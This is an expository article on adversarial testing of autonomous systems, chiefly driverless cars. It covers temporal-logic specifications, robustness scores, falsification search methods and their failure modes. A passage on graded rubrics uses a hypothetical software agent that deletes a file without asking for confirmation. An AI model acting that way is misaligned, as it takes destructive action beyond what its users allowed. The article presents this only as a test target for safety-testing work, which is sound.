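# Adversarial testing of autonomous systems against formal, functional and normative specifications

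## Three types of specification and the parts of a test

Adversarial testing of an autonomous system is a search for situations in which the system breaks requirements set by its makers or the law. A program usually runs the search. It sets up a situation, records how the system behaves, and uses the record to choose a harder situation to try next. Engineers apply the method mostly to driverless cars and driver-assistance software, but also to drones, robots and software agents.

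An autonomous system here means one that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human supervision. This is close to the wording in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), a roadmap of open problems by researchers in a publicly funded British programme. No definition is universally accepted. For *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (2021), Song, Engström and Runeson read 45 papers and questioned practitioners. Some of the people they interviewed thought a system had to change its own behaviour through learning to count as autonomous, while others included systems that follow fixed rules. For testing, this disagreement matters less than what the system has to comply with.

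A specification is a statement of what a system must do or avoid, precise enough to build the system from or check it against. It helps to sort specifications into formal, functional and normative types, and a single situation can illustrate all three.

### One yellow light, three requirements

A driverless car approaches a junction in Britain at 30 miles per hour, and the traffic light turns yellow. (British law calls the colour amber.)

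A *formal specification* is a requirement in a language with exact mathematical semantics, so that a recorded run either satisfies it or does not. The usual choice is some form of temporal logic, which adds a handful of operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if–then". Brindise and Langbort (2023), in *Pointwise-in-Time Explanation for Linear Temporal Logic Rules*, give plain-word readings of the main ones. **G** *p* means that *p* is always true, **F** *p* that *p* eventually occurs, and *p* **W** *q* ("weak until") that *p* stays true either forever or until *q* becomes true. A yellow-light rule could then be:

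$$\mathbf{G}\big((\text{yellow} \wedge \text{canStop}) \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{cross}\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{green})\big)$$

The formula means that at every moment of the run, if the light is yellow and the car can still stop safely before the line, the car does not cross the line until the light is green. Unlike **W**, the ordinary "until" operator, **U**, requires the awaited event to happen. If the formula used **U**, a car waiting correctly at a red light when the recording stops would count as having broken the rule. Because of the arrow, the formula is true of any run in which the light never turns yellow, even if the car drives through a red light. Brindise and Langbort label a rule "inactive" at moments when nothing has triggered it, which distinguishes these cases from those where the rule applied.

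Signal temporal logic, a related language, works with measured quantities such as speed and distance. A run then gets a robustness value, which is the margin by which it passed or failed.

A *functional specification*, written by the car's engineers, states what the system must accomplish and within what limits. For the yellow light, it might require the car to clear the junction or stop short of it, without colliding or braking harder than 3 metres per second squared (an illustrative figure). The requirement normally applies within an *operational design domain*, the stated roads, weather, speeds and tasks for which the engineers built the car. If the domain excludes ice, a skid on ice is still a problem, but it does not violate this specification.

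A *normative specification* describes how the car ought to behave. It comes from law, ethics, social custom or a published policy, such as the documents in which AI companies set out how their language models should act. At the junction, the car has a duty not to hinder pedestrians. Under Rule 170 in *Using the road (159 to 203)*, part of the Highway Code, the official guide for British road users, turning drivers should give way to pedestrians who are crossing, or waiting to cross, the road they are turning into. Rule 194 adds that drivers are not to harass pedestrians by revving or edging forward. Some of the Code's rules, such as Rule 175 on stopping at an amber light, have a capitalised MUST and cite the statute behind it, whereas Rule 170 has only "should". Norms therefore differ in strength even within one official text, and a simple pass or fail does not record that difference.

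The three types overlap, because "formal" describes how a requirement is written, while "functional" and "normative" describe where it comes from. The formula above is a rough version of Rule 175, which makes it both formal and normative, and an engineer could write the braking limit as a formula just as easily. Researchers have formalised quite a lot of law in this way. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) puts Highway Code Rules 170 and 171 into temporal logic, and *REDriver* (2024) uses a language that can express Chinese and Singaporean traffic law. The three-way division is a convenience and not a standard, and others divide requirements differently. For robots in emergencies, for example, Abeywickrama and colleagues set functional requirements beside a group of social, legal, ethical, empathic and cultural ones.

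### Rules written for people

Traffic rules are public and apply to everyone, but it can be hard to test a car against them. Abeywickrama and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Rule 163 of the Highway Code, which says that a driver who has overtaken a slower vehicle should return to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. A learner picks this up with practice, but a program that marks a recorded overtake as pass or fail needs a minimum distance ahead of the other car, in metres, and a maximum time before returning to the left, in seconds. The rule gives neither number, and the sooner a car returns to the left, the more likely it is to cut in.

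A group in Bristol tried the translation anyway. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, take a rule one clause at a time, rephrase the clause as a question about what an outside observer could measure, turn the question into a logical condition on the recorded data, and then review the result by hand, because they know of no other practical way to check it. One rule can easily need five to ten separate checks. For the clause in Rule 163 about not getting too close to the vehicle ahead, they had to pick a distance themselves, and they picked the car's total stopping distance. They estimate this in metres, for a speed *v* in miles per hour, with a curve fitted to the Code's own table:

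$$SD = \underbrace{0.300\,v}_{\text{thinking}} + \underbrace{0.058 - 0.011\,v + 0.015\,v^2}_{\text{braking}}$$

At 30 miles per hour that comes to about 22 metres, including 9 metres of thinking distance. The choice is sensible, but it is theirs rather than the Code's, and it assumes a human driver's reaction time. Other clauses were harder. To decide whether the road is "sufficiently clear ahead" (Rule 162), they needed a geometric model of the whole overtaking manoeuvre, including how aggressively the car would drive. They left out the clause telling drivers not to assume that they can follow another overtaking vehicle, because it concerns the driver's reasoning, which nobody outside the car can observe.

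*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) separates codification, which is finding the logical form of a rule, from concretization, which is defining its terms physically. Codification is often easier. The yellow-light formula took one line, but nearly all of its legal content is in the term *canStop*. According to the Highway Code's *Light signals controlling traffic*, a driver may go on at amber if the car is so close to the line that stopping might cause an accident. That depends on the car's speed, its distance from the line, the road surface and how close the vehicle behind is.

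Suppose a tester uses the 22-metre stopping distance and ignores the van, and the light changes when the car is 25 metres from the line. By that reading the car can stop, so the formula forbids it to cross. But stopping from 30 miles per hour in 25 metres takes a deceleration of at least 3.6 metres per second squared, above the engineers' limit of 3. No way of driving satisfies both specifications, although each looked reasonable alone.

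Better drafting can help with some of this. Harper and colleagues worked from a version of Rule 163 under which drivers should give cyclists at least as much room as they would give a car. The current version adds a guide figure of 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 miles per hour, which a program can check, but above that speed the guidance is only "more space". Social customs may have no text to improve. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe an automated car in a market square full of people wandering across the road. Waiting for a completely clear path is the safest policy, but the car might never get through, and a human driver would creep forward. People know roughly how much creeping is acceptable, although nobody has written it down.

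### The test loop

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) defines a search-based testing problem by four things: the system under test, the search domain (the set of test inputs the search may choose from), a fitness function that scores each run, and an oracle that turns the score into pass or fail. For the yellow light, a test input could be four numbers: the approach speed, the distance from the line when the light changes, the gap to the car behind, and the time when a pedestrian steps off the kerb.

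1. A generator picks values for the four numbers.
2. A simulator, or a crew on a test track, stages the scenario that the numbers describe.
3. The system under test drives through it, while a recorder logs positions, speeds and the state of the light.
4. The oracle decides whether the run satisfied the specification.
5. The score goes back to the generator, which uses it to pick the next values.

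Sorokin and colleagues applied this to software that keeps a car in its lane. Their inputs are road shapes, their score is the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre line, and a run fails when that distance passes a threshold. Their generator is a genetic algorithm. It starts from random roads, then repeatedly selects promising ones, recombines and mutates them, and replaces some of the weaker ones with new random roads until it reaches the limit on runs. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, generates its inputs with a multi-armed bandit, a method that balances returning to promising values against trying new ones. It uses 30 samples for each scenario.

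A *scenario* is a test situation, including its actors, its surroundings and how they change over time. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) splits it into a static part (the map, the lanes, the signs) and a dynamic part (how everything moves). *Coverage* is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised. If a team lists five approach speeds, six distances, and a pedestrian either present or absent, there are 60 combinations, and running 45 of them gives 75% coverage. That figure does not account for anything missing from the list, such as a cyclist.

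The *oracle* decides whether a run satisfied the specification. It can be a program that evaluates a formula, a measured threshold, a person watching the replay, or a language model reading a transcript. According to Song and colleagues, no standard has settled the choice of oracle for autonomous systems. Oracles are often coarse. The one in *Bug2Scenario* (2026) reports collisions, red-light violations, lane invasions and cars that get stuck, so it would not flag a car that stayed in its lane but narrowly missed a pedestrian. When nobody can say what the correct output is, testers sometimes use metamorphic testing, which checks a relation between two runs. For example, repainting the van behind the car should not change whether the car stops.

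Step 5 makes the generator adversarial. Random sampling omits it and draws every input from a fixed distribution, regardless of earlier results. Suppose the car misjudges the light only when the light changes with the car 20 to 22 metres from the line and travelling at 28 to 30 miles per hour. If the sampler draws distances evenly from 0 to 100 metres and speeds evenly from 10 to 40 miles per hour, about one run in 750 meets both conditions. A guided generator may find the failure much sooner, provided that runs close to those conditions score measurably worse than runs far from them. If the fault appears abruptly, scores don't worsen near it, so feedback can't guide the search. Random sampling can also estimate the failure rate on the road, using the share of runs that fail, if its draws match how often each situation occurs in real use. The share of failures in an adversarial campaign doesn't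 estimate that rate, because the generator favours inputs that are likely to cause failures.

Hand-written test lists, the older alternative, are repeatable and easy to explain, but they contain only the cases their writers thought of. Song and colleagues interviewed an automotive solution architect who considered covering all possible cases too expensive and wanted most of the effort to go into the worst ones. This is roughly the argument for adversarial generation, except that someone writing a list has to know beforehand which cases are the worst.

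### What a violation may reveal

Suppose the search finds a counterexample in which the light changes when the car is 25 metres from the line, the car drives on, and the oracle reports a violation. The obvious explanation is a fault in the car, such as a camera that detected the light late or a planner that put too much weight on making progress. Testers are looking for faults of this kind, but the same report can have other causes.

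The specification may be wrong. In this example, the car may have been obeying a braking limit that contradicted the formula. Or the van may have been a metre from its bumper, in which case Rule 175 arguably allowed the car to go on and the formula omitted that exception. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the case of an infusion pump, a hospital device that delivers fluids and drugs. Analysts verifying its specification got a false alarm because the specification was incomplete, and they needed a much more complex specification to remove the alarm.

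The oracle may have misapplied a sound specification. Harper and colleagues warn of "nuisance failure results" from checks that run at the wrong moment, such as a check for smooth braking when the car should be accelerating. An oracle can also be too lenient. Li and colleagues give the example of a green light at a distance that lets the car drive through without changing speed, so that both good and reckless driving would pass the test. A search for violations is poorly suited to finding this second kind of error, because the error produces no violation to examine.

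Finally, the test setting may be at fault. Sorokin and colleagues ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road in three simulators, and the car stayed in its lane in one but left it in the other two. They call a failure valid if it recurs in all three. On average, only 47% of the failures found by searching in a single simulator were valid, against 70% when the search consulted several at once. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than a test on a real road, because the simulators could share a mistake, but the 47% figure is reason not to treat a count of simulated failures as a count of defects. *SimFusion* (2026), which pairs a simulator that needs less compute with a more detailed one, treats missed failures as more serious than spurious ones. A spurious failure in the simpler simulator wastes effort, while a failure that appears only in the detailed one is a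 danger that a search using only the simpler one would miss.

A scenario can also be unfair even when the simulator is accurate. Li and colleagues argue that most methods built around critical scenarios don't account for what the vehicle can physically do, and so reject cars for failing tests that no car could pass. For example, no car travelling at 30 miles per hour could avoid a pedestrian who steps out two metres in front of it. Unless a scenario generator is constrained to exclude such cases, it will find them quickly, because few scenarios produce a worse score for the car.

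## How a specification becomes a search for violations

A guided search needs a score that gets worse as a run comes closer to breaking the specification. When the specification is a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), a short list of rules derives that score from the formula. The rules are simple enough to apply by hand, and several of the ways these searches go wrong follow directly from them.

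### Formulas about measured quantities

An STL formula describes *signals*, which are quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed. Its smallest part is an *atom*, a comparison between a signal and a number, like "speed ≤ 120". Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, build the whole language from atoms, "not", "and", and an "until" with a time window. (A cyber-physical system is a machine under software control.) In the formula φ **U**<sub>[a,b]</sub> ψ, ψ has to become true at some moment between *a* and *b* seconds from now, and φ has to hold up to that moment. The operators **F** ("eventually") and **G** ("always") are abbreviations built from these parts, and they take a time window too. A speed limit for the first 20 seconds of a run is then

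$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} \le 120)$$

The rules for the robustness value, written ρ, follow the formula's structure from the inside out:

| Formula | Robustness value at time *t* |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | 120 − speed at time *t* |
| not φ | −ρ(φ) |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| φ or ψ | the larger of ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) |
| **G**<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | the smallest ρ(φ) in the window |
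| **F**<sub>[a,b]</sub> φ | the largest ρ(φ) in the window |
| φ **U**<sub>[a,b]</sub> ψ | for each moment *t′* in the window, the smaller of ρ(ψ) at *t′* and the lowest ρ(φ) up to *t′*; then the largest of these results |

The rule for "or" follows from the rules for "not" and "and", though *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists it separately. According to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026), several definitions of robustness exist, but testing and monitoring mostly use this one.

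"And" takes the minimum of the two requirements' scores because the combined requirement fails as soon as either one does. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from a cyclist and at least 10 metres from the lorry ahead. If it passes the cyclist at 2.5 metres while 18 metres behind the lorry, the margins are 0.5 and 8, so the score is 0.5. "Always" takes the minimum over time, so a run's score is the score at its worst moment.

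"Until" is harder to picture. Suppose the car must keep at least 10 metres behind the vehicle ahead until it is at least 5 metres into a slip road, which it must reach within 30 seconds. A recorder takes a sample every 10 seconds:

| Time (s) | Gap margin (m) | Slip-road margin (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −45 |
| 10 | 4 | −15 |
| 20 | 6 | 2 |
| 30 | 1 | 20 |

If the "until" ends at 20 seconds, the slip-road margin is 2 and the lowest gap margin so far is 4, so the result is the smaller number, 2. If it ends at 30 seconds, the slip-road margin is 20 but the lowest gap margin has dropped to 1, so the result is 1. Ending it before 20 seconds gives a negative number. The largest result is 2, so the run passes by 2 metres. If the gap margin at 10 seconds had been −1, the score would have been −1, because the lowest gap margin would have stayed at −1 however much later the "until" ended.

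A run satisfies the formula if its value is positive and violates it if its value is negative. A run with a value of zero may or may not satisfy the formula. For example, a car travelling at exactly 120 scores 0 on both "speed ≤ 120" and "speed < 120", but satisfies only the first.

Taking minima and maxima discards information. A single atom at a single moment determines the robustness score, so a car that touches 119 for an instant scores 1, the same as a car that holds 119 for the full 20 seconds. Some variants of robustness also count time, such as how long before a deadline the required event happened.

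### Minimising the robustness value

*Falsification* is the search for a starting state and an input that make the value negative:

$$\min_{x_0,\,u}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\ \mathcal{M}(x_0,u),\ 0\big)$$

Here φ is the formula, *x*₀ the starting state, *u* the input over time, and 𝓜 the simulator, which produces a recorded run from *x*₀ and *u*. The final 0 means that evaluation starts at the beginning of the run. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) uses this value as the score in the test loop, which ends at the first negative score or when the budget of runs is used up. The loop must be able to run the system and record its output, but it does not need access to the system's code.

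Without robustness values, the search would have little information to guide it. Runs that peak at 90 and 119 both pass a limit of 120, so a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't distinguish them. Their robustness values, 30 and 1, show that the second run is closer to a violation and is the better starting point for new tests.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues work through one example in full, applying the speed limit above to a widely used simulation of a car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest, and each run lasts 50 seconds. The tester controls the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325, and the simulator returns the car's speed, engine speed and gear.

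A throttle can vary in infinitely many ways over 50 seconds, so the test uses a simpler description. The tester sets the throttle at seven evenly spaced moments and the brake at three, and the program fills in smooth curves between them. An input is then a list of ten numbers. The search can find only counterexamples that fit these curves, so it would miss a fault that occurs only when someone pumps the brake rapidly between two of those moments.

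For this formula, the robustness value is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. Suppose an input has full throttle at the first three control points, at about 0, 8 and 17 seconds, and no throttle or brake at later points. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, so the score is about +0.4. The car exceeds 120 shortly afterwards, but the formula covers only the first 20 seconds. In a second input, the throttle stays at 100 for all seven points. The first input's throttle started falling after 17 seconds, towards zero at 25, so holding it at 100 adds just enough speed for the car to reach 120.2 at 20 seconds. The score is now about −0.2, which makes the ten numbers that define this input a counterexample.

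Two of the ten numbers, the throttle settings at about 42 and 50 seconds, made no difference because they come too late to affect the first 20 seconds. A numerical optimiser will still use runs to vary them. A score of −0.2 violates the formula just as −20 would, but whether a real car would have exceeded the limit depends on whether the simulator predicts speed to within 0.2.

Falsification normally stops at the first violation. Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage* that such a search reports at most one fault at a time and does not try to exercise the rest of the formula.

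### Ways of choosing the next input

The nested minima and maxima give the score sharp corners and, usually, many local low points where any small change to the input raises the score. This mostly rules out methods that follow a gradient. Many other methods need only inputs and scores, and they differ in what they assume about how the score depends on the input.

*Simulated annealing* makes a small random change to the current input and keeps it if the score falls. To escape local minima, it also sometimes keeps a change that raises the score, but less often as the search goes on. Genetic algorithms, such as the one Sorokin and colleagues used, belong to the same family. Particle swarms, which Bartocci and colleagues use, move a set of inputs towards the best found so far. All three methods assume that similar inputs usually get similar scores. They need almost no computation between runs,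 but they tend to need many runs.

*Bayesian optimisation* suits simulations that take minutes or hours each. It fits a statistical model to the scores so far, then uses it to predict the score of any untried input and how uncertain that prediction is. The next run tests an input whose predicted score is either bad for the system or very uncertain. This works if the score varies smoothly enough for past runs to help predict new ones, and it gets harder as the number of input variables grows.

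Other tools learn a faster approximation of the system, called a *surrogate*, and search that instead. ARIsTEO looks for violations in its surrogate, tries them on the real simulator, and uses any disagreement to refine the surrogate. FReaK fits a linear model, for which exact optimisation methods exist, and calculates which input should come closest to a violation. FalCAuN rounds all signals to a few levels, learns a finite-state machine from the runs, and uses standard verification software to find a path to failure. A surrogate is useful if it is accurate near the failures, but this is hard to achieve because those runs have not been seen yet. Checking each candidate on the original simulator removes false alarms but does not recover failures missing from the surrogate.

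In *tree search*, the program divides the input into stretches of time and treats each choice (brake now, accelerate next) as a branch. It tries some branches a few times and returns to the promising ones, but still occasionally tries neglected ones. This relies on the first choices in a failing input already looking more promising than average, so that a few trials can identify them.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program to act as the environment while the system is running. At each step the program observes the system and chooses the next disturbance, and it earns a reward for bringing the system closer to failure, as in adaptive stress testing. This takes many training runs and a reward that arrives before the failure does, but the resulting test can react to the system's behavior. *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications*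 (Akella, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2023) observes that most existing methods produce static tests, with settings chosen before the run starts, and that a changing environment might reveal more. Its method produces tests that react without using learning. For a four-legged robot that has to reach a goal and avoid moving obstacles, it calculates at each moment which obstacle movement would make the task hardest, whatever software controls the robot. The calculation requires a mathematical model of how the robot moves.

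A recent approach lets a language model choose the next input. In LLM-Falsifier, built by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, the prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and up to ten recent attempts. Each attempt is listed with its score, some output values and the moment that determined the score. The model returns ten numbers, which the simulator uses as the next input.

The names matter a great deal. When the prompt listed ten unnamed dimensions and past scores, OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the limit of 120, and it failed in one run out of ten. When the prompt added the formula and names such as "throttle" and "brake", the same model succeeded in every run, after 1.4 simulations on average. The reasoning that an open-source model printed for the task was simple: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

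Names alone can suggest how to cause a failure, since anyone told to make a car exceed 120 would press the accelerator. The method assumes that names describe the physics and that the physics suggests how to cause the failure, and Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found it less effective where names were less informative. The benchmark has also been public for about a decade, so part of the gain could come from models having seen it in training. Each round is slow, taking about 82 seconds for the strongest model in the study.

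### When one margin hides another

All these methods depend on the score, which can steer the search in the wrong direction. Suppose a requirement says that a car's speed must stay below 120 km/h and its engine speed below 4,780 revolutions per minute (rpm). In one run, the car peaks at 70 km/h and 4,720 rpm. The margins are 50 and 60, and the score is the smaller of the two, 50. The engine is within about 1% of its limit and the car is far below its speed limit, yet the score depends only on the car's speed. Raising the engine speed to 4,729 rpm would not change it. A search that follows this score will try to make the car go faster, even though a slightly higher engine speed would have produced a violation.

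Zhang and colleagues call this the *scale problem*. It depends on an arbitrary choice of units. In revolutions per hour, the engine's margin would be 3,600 and even less visible. With "or", the score is the larger of the two margins, so the larger margin hides the smaller one. One of their examples requires the speed to be above 20 whenever the engine is above 4,000 rpm, which logically means "the engine is at or below 4,000, or the speed is above 20". At 3,000 rpm the engine's part contributes 1,000, and no ordinary change of speed affects the score. The "or" case is more worrying because, according to Zhang and colleagues, most industrial requirements have the form "if this trigger occurs, that countermeasure follows".

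Dividing each margin by its limit would help in the first example, although someone would then have to pick a sensible scale for every signal. Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the margins. Before each run, their program chooses which half of the requirement to try to break, like a gambler choosing between two slot machines. It scores each half by the fraction of its original margin that the search has removed so far. Because this is a ratio, the units cancel. When the halves are joined by "or", both have to fail at the same moment, so the program scores one half only at moments when the other is failing. This works if each half is fairly easy to break on its own. Researchers have similarly split traffic laws into the separate ways they can be broken.

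To test the idea, they multiplied the speed signal and the speed limit by the same power of ten, which leaves the requirement's meaning unchanged. For a group of requirements that joined a speed limit and an engine limit with "and", the established tool Breach found a violation in an average of 29.6 of 30 attempts under the most favourable scaling and 0.2 of 30 under the least favourable. The better of the two slot-machine versions stayed between 27.6 and 29.4 across the scalings. A search with Breach could therefore have failed simply because of the choice of units.

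### Plateaus

Some signals, such as the selected gear, change in jumps. Suppose a car must not select third gear in the first 10 seconds, and the tester writes this as "gear ≤ 2.5" to get a margin. Any run that stays in second gear scores 0.5, whether the engine was idling or the car was about to shift up. The score stays flat until the violation occurs, so even a computationally intensive optimiser does no better than random sampling.

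Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues encountered such a plateau with four requirements about gear changes. LLM-Falsifier found violations of two of them in every run, after about two simulations on average, but never found violations of the other two in ten runs of up to 100 simulations each. Violations of the second pair are probably rarer, and a search on a plateau tends to miss rare violations. Random sampling finds violations of the first pair within 20 simulations on average but needs over 900 for the second, when it succeeds at all.

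One solution is to use information from inside the system. The transmission chooses its gear partly from the engine speed, which varies continuously, so a score based on how far the engine is from the next gear change would guide the search in the right direction. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest giving the language model this kind of information. This requires knowing how the gearbox works, so the tester loses some of the convenience of treating the system as a black box.

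### Requirements that nothing triggers

A run in which the light never turns yellow satisfies the yellow-light formula *vacuously*. Such a run can also get a high robustness score. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so its score is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B), which is high whenever A fails by a wide margin.

Another transmission requirement can give odd scores. If the engine stays at or below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed must stay at or below 35 for the first 4. Suppose a driver floors the accelerator, and the car reaches a speed of 50 within 4 seconds and 4,500 rpm at some point in the run. (The figures are illustrative.) The speed part fails by 15, but the engine condition fails by 1,500, so the requirement doesn't apply and the run passes with a score of +1,500. A gentle run that peaks at 2,900 rpm and reaches a speed of 30 scores only +5. The score is somewhat useful here because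 it favours runs in which the condition holds. But if the trigger is something like a gear change, its margin is flat as well, and nothing guides the search towards runs that would test the requirement.

A campaign can consist almost entirely of vacuous runs, which satisfy "if A then B" only because A never happens. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) examines runs that the falsification tool S-TaLiRo generated on the automatic transmission. One requirement said that after a shift into first gear the car must stay in first for 2.5 seconds. Of 2,000 runs, 1,994 contained no such shift, so only six tested the requirement. Two other requirements had 1,989 and 1,996 vacuous runs out of 2,000, and a fourth had 97 out of 307. Detecting a vacuous run takes little computation, since the check only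 replaces "if A then B" with "A never happens" and tests whether the run satisfies that too.

Sometimes the fault lies in the formula, and then no run can ever break it. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people who knew temporal logic to formalise the statement that at some time in the first 30 seconds the speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. One of them wrote

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\big(\text{speed} > 100 \rightarrow \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} > 100)\big)$$

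"Eventually" needs the if–then statement to be true at only one moment, and it is true whenever the speed is 100 or less. If there is no such moment, the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, and the statement is true at time zero because both its parts are true. Even a parked car therefore satisfies the formula, and the robustness value never goes below zero. The writer should have used "and" instead of the arrow. Mistakes like this don't seem to be rare. Dokhanchi and colleagues also ran an automatic checker on 87 formulas from an earlier study of a graphical specification tool, with participants from a university and from industry. It flagged 19 as always true, impossible to satisfy, or containing parts that made no difference.

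### Requirements without a margin

Many requirements are either met or violated, with no margin to measure. For example, a car must signal before it turns, and a software agent must ask for confirmation before deleting a file. The tester can still write these requirements as formulas and have a program decide whether a run passed. But the tester cannot rank the runs that passed by how close they came to a violation, and so has no reason to expect a guided search to beat a random one.

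One substitute is the distance to a triggering condition, which measures how much a run would have to change before the requirement applied. Bartocci and colleagues define the distance from the current values *v* to a condition ψ as

$$d(v,\psi) = \min_{v' \models \psi}\ \max_{x}\ |v(x) - v'(x)|$$

Each *v′* that satisfies the condition is measured by the largest change it requires in any one variable *x*, and the distance is the smallest of these measurements. If the condition is "*a* is at least 4 and *b* is at most 0", and *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, then *a* has to change by at least 1 and *b* by at least 2, so the distance is 2. Bartocci and colleagues use this distance to reach parts of a formula that no test has exercised yet. They convert the formula into a graph whose arrows carry conditions, pick an arrow that no run has followed, and look for inputs that reduce the distance to its condition.

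The same idea would suit the yellow light. "The light is yellow" has no margin, so a search could instead use the car's distance from the line when the light changes, which does have one, and steer it towards the few metres where stopping is barely possible. But the scale problem returns once the condition involves several quantities, because the formula above then compares metres with seconds.

Mission-level choices, such as which street to take, offer even less to measure. *Automated Test Synthesis via Network Flows*, a thesis chapter adapted from work by Badithela and Murray, argues that minimising robustness suits a vehicle's continuous motion better than its discrete decisions. For discrete decisions, it proposes a test that doesn't use a score. The system's possible moves form a graph, and an algorithm works out which moves to block so that the system can reach its goal only by passing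 through a chosen sequence of places. The test is modelled on a parking exercise in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars, where the organisers used barriers and parked cars to make a vehicle reverse and pull in again several times. This method reliably puts the system in the difficult situation, but someone has to know beforehand which situation is difficult.

For requirements about language or conduct, testers can fall back on a *graded rubric*, a scale on which a person or a language model rates how close a run came to a violation. For the file-deleting agent, a score of 0 might mean that the agent never considered deleting anything, 1 that it proposed a deletion, 2 that it prepared the command without asking, and 3 that it ran the command. A search can then build on the runs that scored 2. The steps are coarse, so plateaus are likely, and the distance from 1 to 2 need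 not equal the distance from 2 to 3.

The sign of a robustness value always agrees with the formula, but a grader applying a rubric can be wrong. A search for high grades will therefore collect runs that the grader misjudged along with runs in which the agent came close to a violation. The tester needs to keep the original yes-or-no rule for deciding what counts as a violation and use the grades only to choose what to try next.

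## What a campaign that finds no violation can show

If a team searches for a week and the car never breaks its specification, the campaign has a *null result*. The car may have no faults of the kind the team looked for, or the search may have been bad at finding them. A poor choice of units was enough to make the tool Breach fail in almost every attempt, and a user could not have learned why from its log.

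A tester can draw conclusions about untested runs only by assuming something that connects them to the tested ones. For a small controller, the assumption might be a limit on its number of internal states. For a car on public roads, the usual assumption is that the tests resembled real use.

### Components with few states

Testing supports the strongest conclusions for *finite-state machines*. Such a machine is always in one of a fixed number of states, and each input produces an output and moves the machine to its next state. Engineers can test it with a *complete test suite*. *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems* (Eder, Huang and Peleska, 2021) defines a suite as complete if, under certain hypotheses, every correct implementation passes all its tests and every faulty one fails at least one.

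A finite number of tests can settle how a machine responds to endless sequences of inputs, provided that we know a limit on its number of states. Suppose that a reference model and the code written from it have two states each and accept three different inputs. If they ever behave differently, some sequence of at most three inputs after a restart will expose the difference. (The general limit is the sum of the two numbers of states, minus one.) There are 27 sequences of three inputs, so 27 clean tests prove that the code matches the model. But if the code contains a hidden counter that disables the emergency stop after its thousandth use, the code has at least a thousand states and could pass all 27 tests without matching the model.

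*Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, 2021) applies the idea to a work cell where a person and a robot share a welding job. A program called a safety supervisor monitors for hazards, such as the person standing near the active welder, and acts to restore safety. It tracks three hazards, each inactive, active or mitigated, so it has at most 27 states.

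An automatic tool selects the supervisor's behaviour from a mathematical model of the cell, which includes probabilities for what the person and the machines do. It then translates that behaviour separately into C++ code that will run in the cell and into a simpler reference machine. The tests compare the code with the reference machine. Trying every input sequence up to the general limit is infeasible because that limit is 53 inputs. Gleirscher and Peleska use the H-Method, which brings the machine into each state, applies each input there, and adds further inputs that distinguish the resulting state from the others.

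Gleirscher and Peleska's proof needs two hypotheses, one about how many control states the code has and one about how its conditions and outputs might be wrong. In safety-critical work, analysts have access to the source code and can check both hypotheses without running it. If both hold, passing every test proves that the code responds to every sequence of inputs exactly as the reference machine does. To make sure that the test equipment doesn't mask errors, Gleirscher and Peleska also plant faults in the code and check that the suite catches them. They describe the work as in progress, and the welding cell is their only example.

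The proof covers only the code and the reference machine, so it cannot correct a mistake in the model of the cell. If people walk up to the welder more often than the model assumes, the risk may be unacceptable even if the code is correct.

Eder and colleagues give a similar example, an autonomous freight train whose controller reads continuous quantities, such as position, but can only tell the engine to accelerate, coast or brake. The code treats every confidence value of 0.9 or more the same, so one value from that range can stand for all. This reduces a continuous input to a few classes, and the finite-state methods apply again. A complete suite can prove that the controller brakes whenever the obstacle detector reports an obstacle, but not that the detector will report one. Eder and colleagues claim proofs only for individual software modules, and they test the whole train with simulated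 and real scenarios. A neural network that interprets camera images has no comparable thresholds from which to form classes.

### Grids over continuous inputs

If a tester knows how quickly the robustness value can change, each run also rules out violations close to it. Suppose that moving from input *x* to input *y* changes the value by at most *L* times the distance between them:

$$|\rho(x)-\rho(y)| \le L\cdot d(x,y)$$

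If every possible input lies within a distance δ of a tested one, and every tested input scored above *L*δ, then no input violates the formula.

Suppose the speed limit is again 120 and the throttle stays at one setting throughout each run. Suppose also, for illustration, that one point of throttle changes the top speed by at most 0.5. The tester tries settings of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Every setting is within 5 points of a tested one, so its margin below the limit is at most 2.5 smaller than the margin at that tested setting. If the smallest tested margin is 4, the car keeps to the limit at every constant throttle setting. If it is 2, the tests don't rule out a violation between tested settings, and the tester needs a finer grid.

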